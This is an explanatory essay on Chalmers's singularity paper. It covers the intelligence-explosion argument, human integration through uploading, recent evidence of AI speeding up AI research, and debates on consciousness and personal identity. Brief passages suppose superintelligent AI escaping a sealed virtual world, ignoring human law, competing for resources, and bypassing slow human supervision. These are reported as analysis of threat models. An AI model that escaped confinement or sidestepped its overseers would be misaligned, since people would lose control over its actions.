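# David Chalmers on whether humans must integrate with AI to keep pace

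## What did Chalmers say about humans keeping up with AI?

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher of mind who named the "hard problem of consciousness", the question of why physical processes in a brain come with any experience. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he asked whether machines far more intelligent than people are coming, how people could make their arrival go well, and what place would remain for humans afterwards. He favoured "integration", by which he meant humans becoming superintelligent themselves, and he thought they would probably have to give up their biological brains to do it. His position is more guarded than the common summary that "humans must integrate with AI or be left behind".

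### How the paper came about

Chalmers began as a mathematician. He said in the National Portrait Gallery's *Interview with David Chalmers* that he was drawn early to foundational questions and increasingly felt that philosophy was deeper than mathematics. His interest in AI goes back to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He recalled in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he started thinking there about machines that design better machines. The idea felt like his own, though he suspected that others had influenced him, and he had already come across it in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In 1996 he argued on Australian television that such machines were possible. A year later he found the word "singularity" on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers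 of AI.

The paper grew out of an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit. According to the press release for the Singularity Summit (2009), this was the fourth annual summit, held on 3 and 4 October at the 92nd Street Y in New York. Chalmers was then director of the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, the organisers billed him alongside Kurzweil, the best-known popular advocate of the singularity. David Wood, who was in the audience, thought Chalmers was the star speaker of the day. According to Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), much of the talk was about how to develop AI inside a sealed simulated world, where people could study it before it had any contact with them. Chalmers then turned to what humans should do about the result.

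The written version appeared the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and ran to 59 pages. Chalmers laid out each argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He claimed no originality for the main themes, which he said others had discussed many times, mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. He wanted philosophers and scientists to take the subject up, and suggested tentatively that they had neglected it because the whole idea seemed speculative. He had already met some of that resistance after a talk at the City University of New York in November 2009, when the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he read too much science fiction.

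### The terms

Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence by comparison with humans. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For his argument, he measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system could qualify as AI++ whether or not it had any experiences.

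An intelligence explosion is the process that leads from one level to the next. A machine more intelligent than its designers will be better at designing machines, so it can build a successor more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. Chalmers took this reasoning from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Chalmers used the word "singularity" only for this process, although other writers use it loosely for any technological change too fast to predict.

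Chalmers's case for superintelligence has three steps: there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought there was a better than even chance of it before 2100.

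The rest of the vocabulary is about what people might do to themselves.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Enhancement | Raising the abilities of a brain, or of an emulation of one, beyond present human levels |
| Brain emulation | A computer simulation of a brain's internal processes, close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour |
| Uploading | Moving a mind from a brain to a computer |
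| Gradual uploading | Replacing parts of the brain one at a time while the person goes on functioning |
| Destructive uploading | Scanning a brain by a method that destroys it, then running the resulting model on a computer |
| Reconstructive uploading | Building an emulation of a person from records such as brain scans, recordings and writings |

Chalmers speaks of uploading followed by enhancement because, past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately makes the copy more faithful but not more intelligent. Going beyond the human level requires changing the copy. Enhancement can also happen without uploading. Chalmers listed genetic, pharmacological, surgical and even educational ways of improving a living brain, along with implants and the "extended mind". He had developed that last idea, that a person's tools and surroundings can form part of their thinking, with the philosopher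 Andy Clark in 1998.

Chalmers stipulated that the human baseline was fixed at present-day standards and that anyone with nonbiological parts in their cognitive system was artificial. A person with powerful enough brain implants would therefore be an AI+. In the section of his paper titled "Integration into a Post-Singularity World", he described people turning into systems of the same rank as the machines, rather than humans and machines joining up or learning to work together. Even heavy daily use of an AI model would not count as integration in this sense.

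### The passage in section 8

In the key passage, about a page long, Chalmers asked what place humans would have if "we create a world with AI+ or AI++ systems". He saw four options (extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration) and preferred the last, in which "we become superintelligent systems ourselves". The obvious routes were to enhance the brain directly, or to emulate it and then enhance the emulation.

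Chalmers wrote that in the long run, "if we are to match the speed and capacity of ...", humans "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". The biological core is the living brain tissue that an enhanced mind would still depend on. This tissue might be replaced part by part, or the brain might be scanned, loaded into a computer and enhanced there.

Chalmers's sentence states what people would have to do to match the speed and capacity of superintelligent machines, without recommending that they try. Matching the machines is much more demanding than surviving alongside them, living well, or keeping some say in what happens, and the sentence doesn't apply to people who would settle for those. The phrase "in the long run" also sets no date. Chalmers allowed that enhanced brains might play an important part early on, before their limits began to matter.

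Chalmers also qualified his claim with "probably". He hedged in the same way elsewhere, where he only *suspected* that enhancement which keeps the biological core would be at best a first stage. He ranked the four options no more firmly, writing that living as inferiors "may be unworkable" and that living as the machines' peers is "much preferable". He was expressing a strong preference, which falls well short of saying that humans have no alternative.

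The ranking also depends on whose interests count. Chalmers introduced it as a judgement "from a self-interested standpoint". He had earlier distinguished how good a future would be for oneself and the people one cares about from how good it would be from a neutral point of view, and the answers may differ. Replacing humans entirely with nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad for humans, but "there is a case that it would be objectively good", he wrote, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He thought that either enhancing human beings or creating an objectively better species could turn out to be morally better. His preference for integration is therefore a view about what humans have reason to want for themselves, and he did not argue that an impartial observer would share it.

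### His closing answer

Chalmers ended the paper by briefly answering three questions, the last of which was how humans can integrate into a post-singularity world. His answer was uploading followed by enhancement, with gradual uploading for people still alive when the technology arrives and reconstructive uploading for everyone else.

Chalmers said that if he had to choose between uploading and staying in "an increasingly slow biological embodiment", he would be happy to upload, as long as the gradual method was available. He was confident that this method was the safest, and reasonably confident that a person would survive it. He would hesitate before destructive uploading. "Increasingly slow" presumably means slow compared with everything else, since the brain's own speed would not change.

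Chalmers also considered reconstruction, in which a superintelligence would rebuild a person from whatever they had left behind. That might be brain images and genetic material, or only videos, letters and the memories of friends. He thought it "not out of the question" that a superintelligence could go a long way toward rebuilding the person from such records. His own plan for being reconstructed was to write about the singularity, in the hope that his successors would bring him back "if only to prove me wrong".

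The joke fits poorly with the popular summary, "integrate or be left behind," which suggests a deadline. On Chalmers's account, a person could live and die entirely biological and still join the post-singularity world later if reconstruction is a way of surviving, but he was unsure whether it is.

### "Integrate or be left behind"

Chalmers never says in the paper that humans must integrate with AI. The phrase "left far behind" appears once, where he quotes Good's prediction that after an intelligence explosion "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". That prediction is about relative intelligence. In the quoted passage, Good doesn't say what would happen to people or offer them a way to avoid the outcome. Getting from there to the slogan requires treating Good's prediction as a threat and Chalmers's preferred option as the escape from it.

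Before Chalmers's paper was published, a report from the Summit attributed to him something close to the claim that humans must integrate with AI. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) listed three choices for humans: integrate with the AI, coexist with it as a lower form of life, or pull the plug. The reporter concluded that "Chalmers sees integration as the only way to go". Wood, who heard the same talk, wrote that Chalmers offered a range of choices, then selected uploading and defended it. Both accounts identify the option he favoured, but Wood's wording is closer to the published text.

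The magazine's report also gives a different reason from the paper. According to Popular Science, people would have to computerise themselves because no higher intelligence would willingly integrate with a lower one. Chalmers may have said something like this on stage, or the reporter may have added it. In the paper, Chalmers cited the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, and he allowed that the machines might help if their designers had made them value human enhancement.

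The slogan has some basis. Chalmers thought that living as inferiors "threatens to greatly diminish the significance of our lives", and a reader who shares that fear could fairly take the passage as a warning. But his claim was conditional. He thought that if superintelligent machines arrive and humans want to match them, humans will probably have to give up their biological brains in the end, and that this looks better from a human point of view than the alternatives. He didn't assume that such machines would arrive, saying that a singularity was "certainly not out of the question".

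### Later versions of the passage

Chalmers continued to treat the human future as an open question. In a public lecture in May 2010, according to the abstract published as Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), he asked whether the systems of a post-singularity world will be conscious, and then, "Can we be among them?" Two years later, replying to commentators on the paper, he argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it.

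In 2014, an excerpt from the paper appeared as the chapter *Mind Uploading* in *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection edited by Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick. The chapter opens with the sentence about the biological core. It keeps the "if" and the "probably" but omits the four options that the paper lists just before the sentence, along with the explanation of why anyone would want to match the machines. Without that context, readers can easily overlook the condition "if we are to match" and read the sentence as a forecast.

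Chalmers also made other changes for the new setting. He dropped the three closing questions and answers, cut some of the more abstract material on personal identity, and in several places replaced talk of a post-singularity world with plainer phrases such as "a future of artificial intelligence". He still said he would be happy to upload, given the choice and the gradual method.

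## Why does he think humans would have to give up biology?

Chalmers gave his reasons in different parts of the 2010 paper and never put them together as one argument. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. There will be AI++, unless something prevents it.
2. Humans will then face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.
3. Extinction, isolation and inferiority are each bad or unworkable.
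4. Integration means matching the machines.
5. Brains have limits of speed and architecture, so enhancement that keeps a biological core is at best a first stage.

If all five hold, anyone who wants a good place in such a world will probably have to give up the biological brain eventually. Chalmers defended the prediction of AI++ over more than a dozen pages but dealt with the four options in a few short paragraphs, and they need more defence than that.

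### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The prediction rests on three premises. One, which Chalmers called the equivalence premise, is that there will be AI at least equal to human intelligence. He defended it mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that a close enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argued that if evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. In 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might have been extraordinarily lucky. Humans would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however unlikely that was, because planets without it have no one to observe them.

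The extension premise, which leads from AI to AI+, depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, because, as he noted, getting better at sex would not produce genius babies. Neither does brain emulation on its own. Machine learning probably does, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing the program directly, but he considered machine learning a possible route, and AI companies have since taken it.

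The amplification premise leads from AI+ to AI++. For this step, Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. The first AI+, called AI₁, is more intelligent than its builder by some margin δ. If every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series reaches AI++ after enough generations. The crucial assumption is the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its maker could then build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself.

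### Does intelligence compound?

Suppose AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, the figure Chalmers used as an illustration. With steady gains of 10%, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. He also gave an example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then rise by only about 21% in total (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21), with nearly all of the increase in the first four generations. A gentler decline, with each gain nine-tenths of the one before, would also prevent an explosion, because intelligence would level off at about 2.7 times its starting level.

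Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious "structural obstacle", his term for a reason why systems might be unable to keep building better ones. But he expected 10% gains to lead to breakthroughs, and so to larger gains in the next generation. For example, he suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

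The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions rule out such a series, since each increase must be at least δ. This answers the formal objection, but not the disputed question of whether real machines would keep improving by that much. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument and that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on that thesis.

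The philosopher David Thorstad later granted, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputed the growth that is supposed to follow. He thought the Turing example comes from one moment early in the history of computing, when there were plenty of easy discoveries to make, and can't show that growth will stay proportionate through many generations. He also thought it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries, he suggested, were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems.

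Thorstad also gave reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they needed enormous amounts of money and labour to keep going. Growth can also run into physical limits or a single bottleneck. And exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. He thought a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needed much stronger evidence than anyone had offered.

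These objections count more against writers who expect superintelligence within days or months than against Chalmers, who allowed decades. At one generation a year, 49 generations of 10% gains would fit his timetable. But his argument requires that the gains not shrink much along the way, and one example from the early days of computing is very weak support for that.

Chalmers also argued in 2012 that even if algorithms could not get much better, faster and more numerous machines would come close to AI++ anyway. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thought it would be at least as far beyond a human as a human is beyond a dog. This argument is nearly enough to explain why humans would have to give up biology. A person with a living brain would have much the same trouble matching machines of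 roughly human ability that think a thousand times faster as they would matching a superintelligence.

### The 2010 forecasts and the evidence in 2026

In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI would be a surprise before about 2040 but had better than even odds of arriving by 2100. Those forecasts now look too cautious. He also thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The newsletter Understanding AI compares models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. The model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours. Most people could not do that work at all. If the standard is average human intelligence, judged only by behaviour, such systems arguably already meet it, at least in programming.

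Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better method can speed up progress without any AI designing its successor, so this finding is little evidence either way on the amplification premise.

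METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on that premise more directly. Researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

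Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR also observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

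This is much better evidence for the proportionality thesis than the Turing example. It concerns the effect of AI on the design of AI, so it doesn't rely on inferring design skill from intelligence, and it comes from a field that has already made many of its easy discoveries. But Thorstad's complaint about sampling one point on a curve still applies, because a year or so of faster progress, with people still involved in the research, can't show whether gains would continue over dozens of generations. Chalmers himself also raised the worry that machines might get steadily better at programming without getting better at much else, such as solving social problems, and evidence from well-defined tasks doesn't rule that out.

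### The four options

Chalmers took it as obvious that extinction would be bad from a self-interested standpoint if AI++ arrived. Under isolation, people and machines would live apart, perhaps with one or both in a virtual world, and have little or no contact. He objected that this would be a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that many people would find unattractive. That objection is fairly weak, since some communities already keep modern technology at a distance and like the way they live as a result.

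A better objection appears elsewhere in the same paper, where Chalmers argued that nobody could confine a superintelligence to a sealed virtual world if it wanted to get out, and that machines in the physical world might compete with people for space and energy. Isolation would therefore last only as long as the machines allowed it.

Chalmers argued against humans living as inferiors to machines for two reasons. The machines would be enormously faster, which might make the arrangement unworkable, and human lives would lose much of their significance. If a machine thought a thousand times faster than a person, waiting one minute for a person's reply would be like a person waiting about 17 hours, and waiting through eight hours of human sleep would be like waiting about eleven months.

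Still, an ordinary computer performs billions of operations between two keystrokes without harming the person typing. A fast machine can do other things while it waits. Speed becomes a serious problem when the machines' work requires human agreement, as it might in politics, trade or the supervision of the machines themselves. Waiting for people to agree would then cause delays, and anyone in a hurry would have a reason to proceed without them. The difference in speed therefore threatens people's share in decisions more than their ability to live alongside the machines.

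The economist Robin Hanson thought that familiar institutions such as legal contracts could handle the conflict, much as they handle conflicts between older and younger generations. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to bargain with, or that machines with so much more power would have much incentive to respect human law. If he was right, how machines treated humans less capable than themselves would depend mainly on what the machines valued.

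The worry about significance is harder to assess, because Chalmers stated it without much argument. Being outclassed doesn't by itself make a life less significant. Chess players kept playing after computers overtook them, and parents matter no less to their children because other adults are cleverer. The worry is more serious for people who find their purpose in making discoveries or helping to decide where society goes, because the human contribution may make no difference if machines can do those things sooner and better. Chalmers mentioned that some intellectual endeavours might come to seem pointless. Becoming a peer of the machines would only partly help, since one superintelligence among millions might not contribute much either.

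Chalmers conceded that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, though he would still much prefer to be their peer. Such machines would have a reason to put up with slow humans, so the practical objection would mostly disappear. Anyone who mainly wanted a safe and pleasant life would then have little reason to give up a brain for it. But a superintelligence might fulfil human values by changing them, a danger Chalmers raised in another context. A machine that cared only about happiness could make people content with almost anything. Designers might do better to aim for machines that also valued human choice and achievement, which would weaken the objection about significance as well.

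The list of options also overlooks the possibility that some people might upload while others stayed biological. Those who stayed would be inferiors, but they would live among superintelligences that had once been human and would probably keep the same basic values, as Chalmers expected of enhanced humans and emulations. That seems much less bleak than living under alien machines. A person could also live as an inferior for some decades and integrate later, once the technology had a record of working.

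Another possibility is AI that answers questions and carries out tasks but has no goals of its own, so that even very capable machines would remain tools. Chalmers thought this would probably be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually create autonomous systems, if only by emulating brains.

### Not building AI+

All four options assume that AI+ already exists, so they don't include deciding not to build it. Yet Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivational. People might not want to create AI+, governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means, or the first AI+ systems might decline to build successors.

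Chalmers was not confident that prevention could last. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to stop AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. In 2012 he had a similar doubt about AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would prevent anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks. A nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so rival systems would probably be a generation ahead by the time it was ready. A worldwide project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could wreck it.

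Competitive pressure is also the central difficulty in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. The letter came out in July with signatures from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. The signatories did not call for a halt, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

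The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The motivational obstacle is more credible than it was in 2010 because some of the people building these systems want the option of slowing down. But the signatories also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is much the same reasoning as at West Point. Even if AI++ arrived in the end, slowing down would give people longer to decide whether to give up biology.

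### The limits of a brain

AI++ is defined by a fixed level of intelligence, but to match the machines, people would have to keep up as the machines improve. A heavily enhanced brain might conceivably pass that level and still fall behind.

Chalmers thinks ordinary human progress would be far too slow to keep pace with AI. Hanson pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, as another source of growing intelligence. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which might get humans to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

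Deliberate enhancement could go faster, and Chalmers thought that enhanced people might even start an intelligence explosion by finding better and better methods of enhancement. But he expected them to be limited by the speed of biological processing, and perhaps by the brain's architecture. He gave no figures, but the point about speed is plausible. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can operate billions of times a second. The brain runs vast numbers of neurons at once, so this ratio doesn't translate directly into speed of thought. Still, an emulation of a brain could run faster on a faster computer, while living tissue can't be upgraded in an equivalent way.

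Adding implants would not solve the problem. In arguing against an intelligence explosion, Thorstad pointed out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. The same arithmetic supports Chalmers. If a tenth of a person's thinking time has to go through living tissue, they can think at most ten times faster, however good the implants are. To keep up with a machine a thousand times faster, they would have to cut the tissue's share to a thousandth, which would leave it very little of the thinking to do.

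The point about architecture is more speculative. Genetic engineering might change the layout of a brain, but the result would still be biological by Chalmers's rough test, which was whether a system is based on DNA. His response to a parody of Good's argument, which he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, suggests why he expected limits anyway. In the parody, if people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the parody might fail because the brain's limited capacity could make returns diminish, whereas a defender of Good's argument could say that the design of AI is different.

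The arithmetic about implants assumes that the living brain takes part in every train of thought. Someone might keep their brain but let fast artificial parts do nearly all the thinking, using the brain only occasionally. The argument doesn't rule this out, but it would be unclear whether the fast thinker was the person or a machine attached to the person.

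## Would a person survive being uploaded?

Integration, in Chalmers's sense, requires people to become superintelligent themselves. An upload could match any machine in speed and capacity without meeting this requirement. If it had no experiences, nobody would be there to benefit from its abilities. If it was conscious but was a different person with the same memories, the person who wanted to keep up would be dead. No intelligence test would reveal either failure, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

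He is fairly confident that an upload would be conscious. He is much less sure that it would be the same person.

### Would the upload be conscious?

No instrument can detect consciousness, and no theory of why brains produce it is generally accepted. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the same organisation as a brain would be conscious too. Biological theorists hold that it depends on living tissue, or at least on physical powers that a digital computer lacks. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He points out that although nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he knows of no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

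Chalmers's main argument is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. A tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron in a living brain, learns how that neuron responds to its inputs, and takes over its function. It repeats this with one neuron after another until a computer performs the functions of them all. If each replacement is perfect, the rest of the brain keeps working exactly as before. The person behaves normally throughout and tells anyone who asks that they are conscious.

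The person's experience might vanish suddenly when the robot replaces some particular component. But the robot could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces, and experience would then either fade over the ten or vanish at one of them. Dividing the pieces further leads either to a gradual fade or to a single neuron, or part of one, that makes the difference between rich experience and none. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that so small a part could make that difference.

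Experience might instead fade, with colours turning to shades of grey, say, or sight disappearing while hearing remained. But the person would go on describing bright colours and would apparently believe the description, so they would be conscious but badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too. He thinks the remaining possibility, that experience persists throughout, is by far the most plausible. Because of a further argument, which he calls "dancing qualia", he also believes that the upload's experiences would be of the same kind as the original's.

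The argument is weakest where it rules out fading. The person can't notice any change, because noticing would alter what they said or did, and perfect replacements rule that out. Their failure to notice is therefore no evidence that nothing has faded. The argument depends on how incredible it would be for someone to be so wrong about their own experience.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), worried that a person's conscious experience could fade as implants gradually replaced their brain. He compared this to Alzheimer's disease, in which people tend to discover what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone whose implants did everything correctly would never fail, so they could lose their experience with nothing to alert them. Chalmers conceded in 2012 that such fading is strange but logically possible. He thinks the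 thought experiment gives good but inconclusive reasons to believe that uploads would be conscious, much like the reasons for believing that other people are.

He also expects most doubts to disappear once people have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded and behave as they always did. He may well be right about how people would react, but these friends and relatives would behave the same way whether or not they had lost anything.

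### Can a computer do what neurons do?

The thought experiment assumes that a computer can reproduce the behaviour of every part of the brain. If it can't, the perfect replacement that the argument depends on is impossible. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons are not fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the biochemistry behind the adaptation, and that it would only have to match the brain to within ordinary background noise. Doing this for a human brain would be far beyond present technology, but the difference is one of degree.

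The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised a more basic doubt in a 2014 chapter replying to Chalmers. According to a review published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Pigliucci compared an emulated brain to a computer model of photosynthesis, which produces no food. He also argued that neurons have to grow, form connections, and release and respond to chemicals, and that nobody knows whether artificial ones could do this well enough. The reviewer agreed that nobody knows which details of the brain an emulation would need to copy.

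This is a good reason not to upload anyone yet, but it doesn't show that uploading could never work. Chalmers accepts that simulating something often fails to reproduce it, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But he thinks consciousness is more like computing, where a simulated computer is a computer, because consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of organisation. The comparison with photosynthesis works only if he is wrong about this, so it can't be used to show that he is wrong.

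Pigliucci also noted that the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what computers can calculate, covers only step-by-step procedures, so it doesn't guarantee that a computer can simulate every physical machine. The IEET reviewer thought this objection relied on too narrow an idea of computation. The objection does show, though, that Chalmers's assumption needs support from evidence about neurons, because the theory of computation can't establish it alone.

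### The biological view

John Searle, the best-known defender of the biological view, imagined sitting in a room and using an English rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. People outside would think a native speaker had written the answers, but he would not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by following rules, doesn't understand anything either. He wrote that "mental states are biological phenomena", as much a part of life as digestion or growth.

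Blackford and Broderick (2014), in *Intelligence Unbound*, report that Pigliucci thinks Chalmers overstates this view. Searle and Pigliucci deny that running a program is enough for consciousness, but they allow that some unknown nonbiological system might have the same causal powers as a brain. If they are right, a person might survive having their brain replaced with the right kind of artificial tissue, even though an emulation on a digital computer would be unconscious. Replacing the brain would then help people keep pace with AI only if that tissue could work much faster than neurons.

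By 2026, philosophers were also applying the idea of "mortal computation" to uploading. An ordinary program can outlive its computer because another computer can run it. In mortal computation, the processing depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and ends when that hardware does. If brains work this way, they contain no separate program to move. Defenders of uploading can reply that the emulation should include those peculiarities too. But a more detailed emulation runs more slowly on a given computer, and speed was one of the main reasons for uploading.

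Agar suggested that an upload might think too quickly to be conscious, since the brain's fastest processes, such as keeping the body balanced or judging the flight of a ball, are unconscious. Slowing the upload down would avoid this problem but remove much of the reason for uploading. For a functionalist like Chalmers, speed shouldn't matter, because speeding up every part of a system equally leaves its organisation unchanged, though nobody has observed a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one.

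### BioDave and DigiDave

Even a conscious upload might be a different person. If someone made a molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers, the twin would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin. Sharing a pattern of organisation doesn't make two beings one person, so the replacement argument as it stands can't settle whether an upload would be the original person.

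Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does. On psychological theories, survival depends on the right kind of continuity between mental states, including memories. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view but says he has no settled opinion.

His argument for pessimism begins with a harmless scan. Suppose a computer runs an upload of Dave, called DigiDave, while the original brain and body, called BioDave, carry on as before. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. Now suppose the scan had destroyed the brain. DigiDave would be the same as before. If he wasn't Dave while the brain survived, it is hard to see how destroying it could make him Dave. Pigliucci used much the same reasoning to conclude that destructive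 uploading is suicide.

An optimist could say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. That would be BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. But whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what happened to a different body, which many people find unacceptable. The optimist could instead say that DigiDave is Dave whether or not BioDave exists. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so BioDave and DigiDave would have to be the same person, even if one was asleep while the other was shopping.

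Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the harmless scan as a case of fission, in which one person divides into two. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a brain whose two halves go on working in separate bodies. He held that the original person isn't strictly identical to either of the resulting people but has a relation to both that matters as much as identity does. In the same way, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, though this leaves open which of them owns his house.

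### One per cent a month

The argument for optimism begins with gradual uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job, until after 100 months nothing biological is left. Writing Daveₙ for the result after *n* months, and Dave₀ for Dave at the start, Chalmers argues roughly as follows:

1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
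2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill a person. Chalmers would then repeat the argument with smaller and smaller pieces, until the objector had to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, even though neurons die all the time and no one thinks the person dies too.

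An objector could say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. That reply won't persuade a biological theorist, because ordinary turnover replaces living matter with more living matter. It works better against people who think psychological continuity is what matters but are uneasy about silicon.

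Dave could also stay awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons wouldn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream would run from the first replacement to the last. Chalmers thinks this is an extremely strong basis for saying that the same person is there at the end.

Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced instantly, which is a form of destructive uploading. So Dave seems to survive destructive uploading, but the argument about BioDave and DigiDave implied that it kills him.

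The arguments conflict because destructive uploading has the same result as a harmless scan, which seems to produce a copy, but is also the fastest possible version of gradual replacement, which seems to preserve the person. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement carry a person's identity from one system to the next. Similarly, a ship remains the same ship when its owners replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one.

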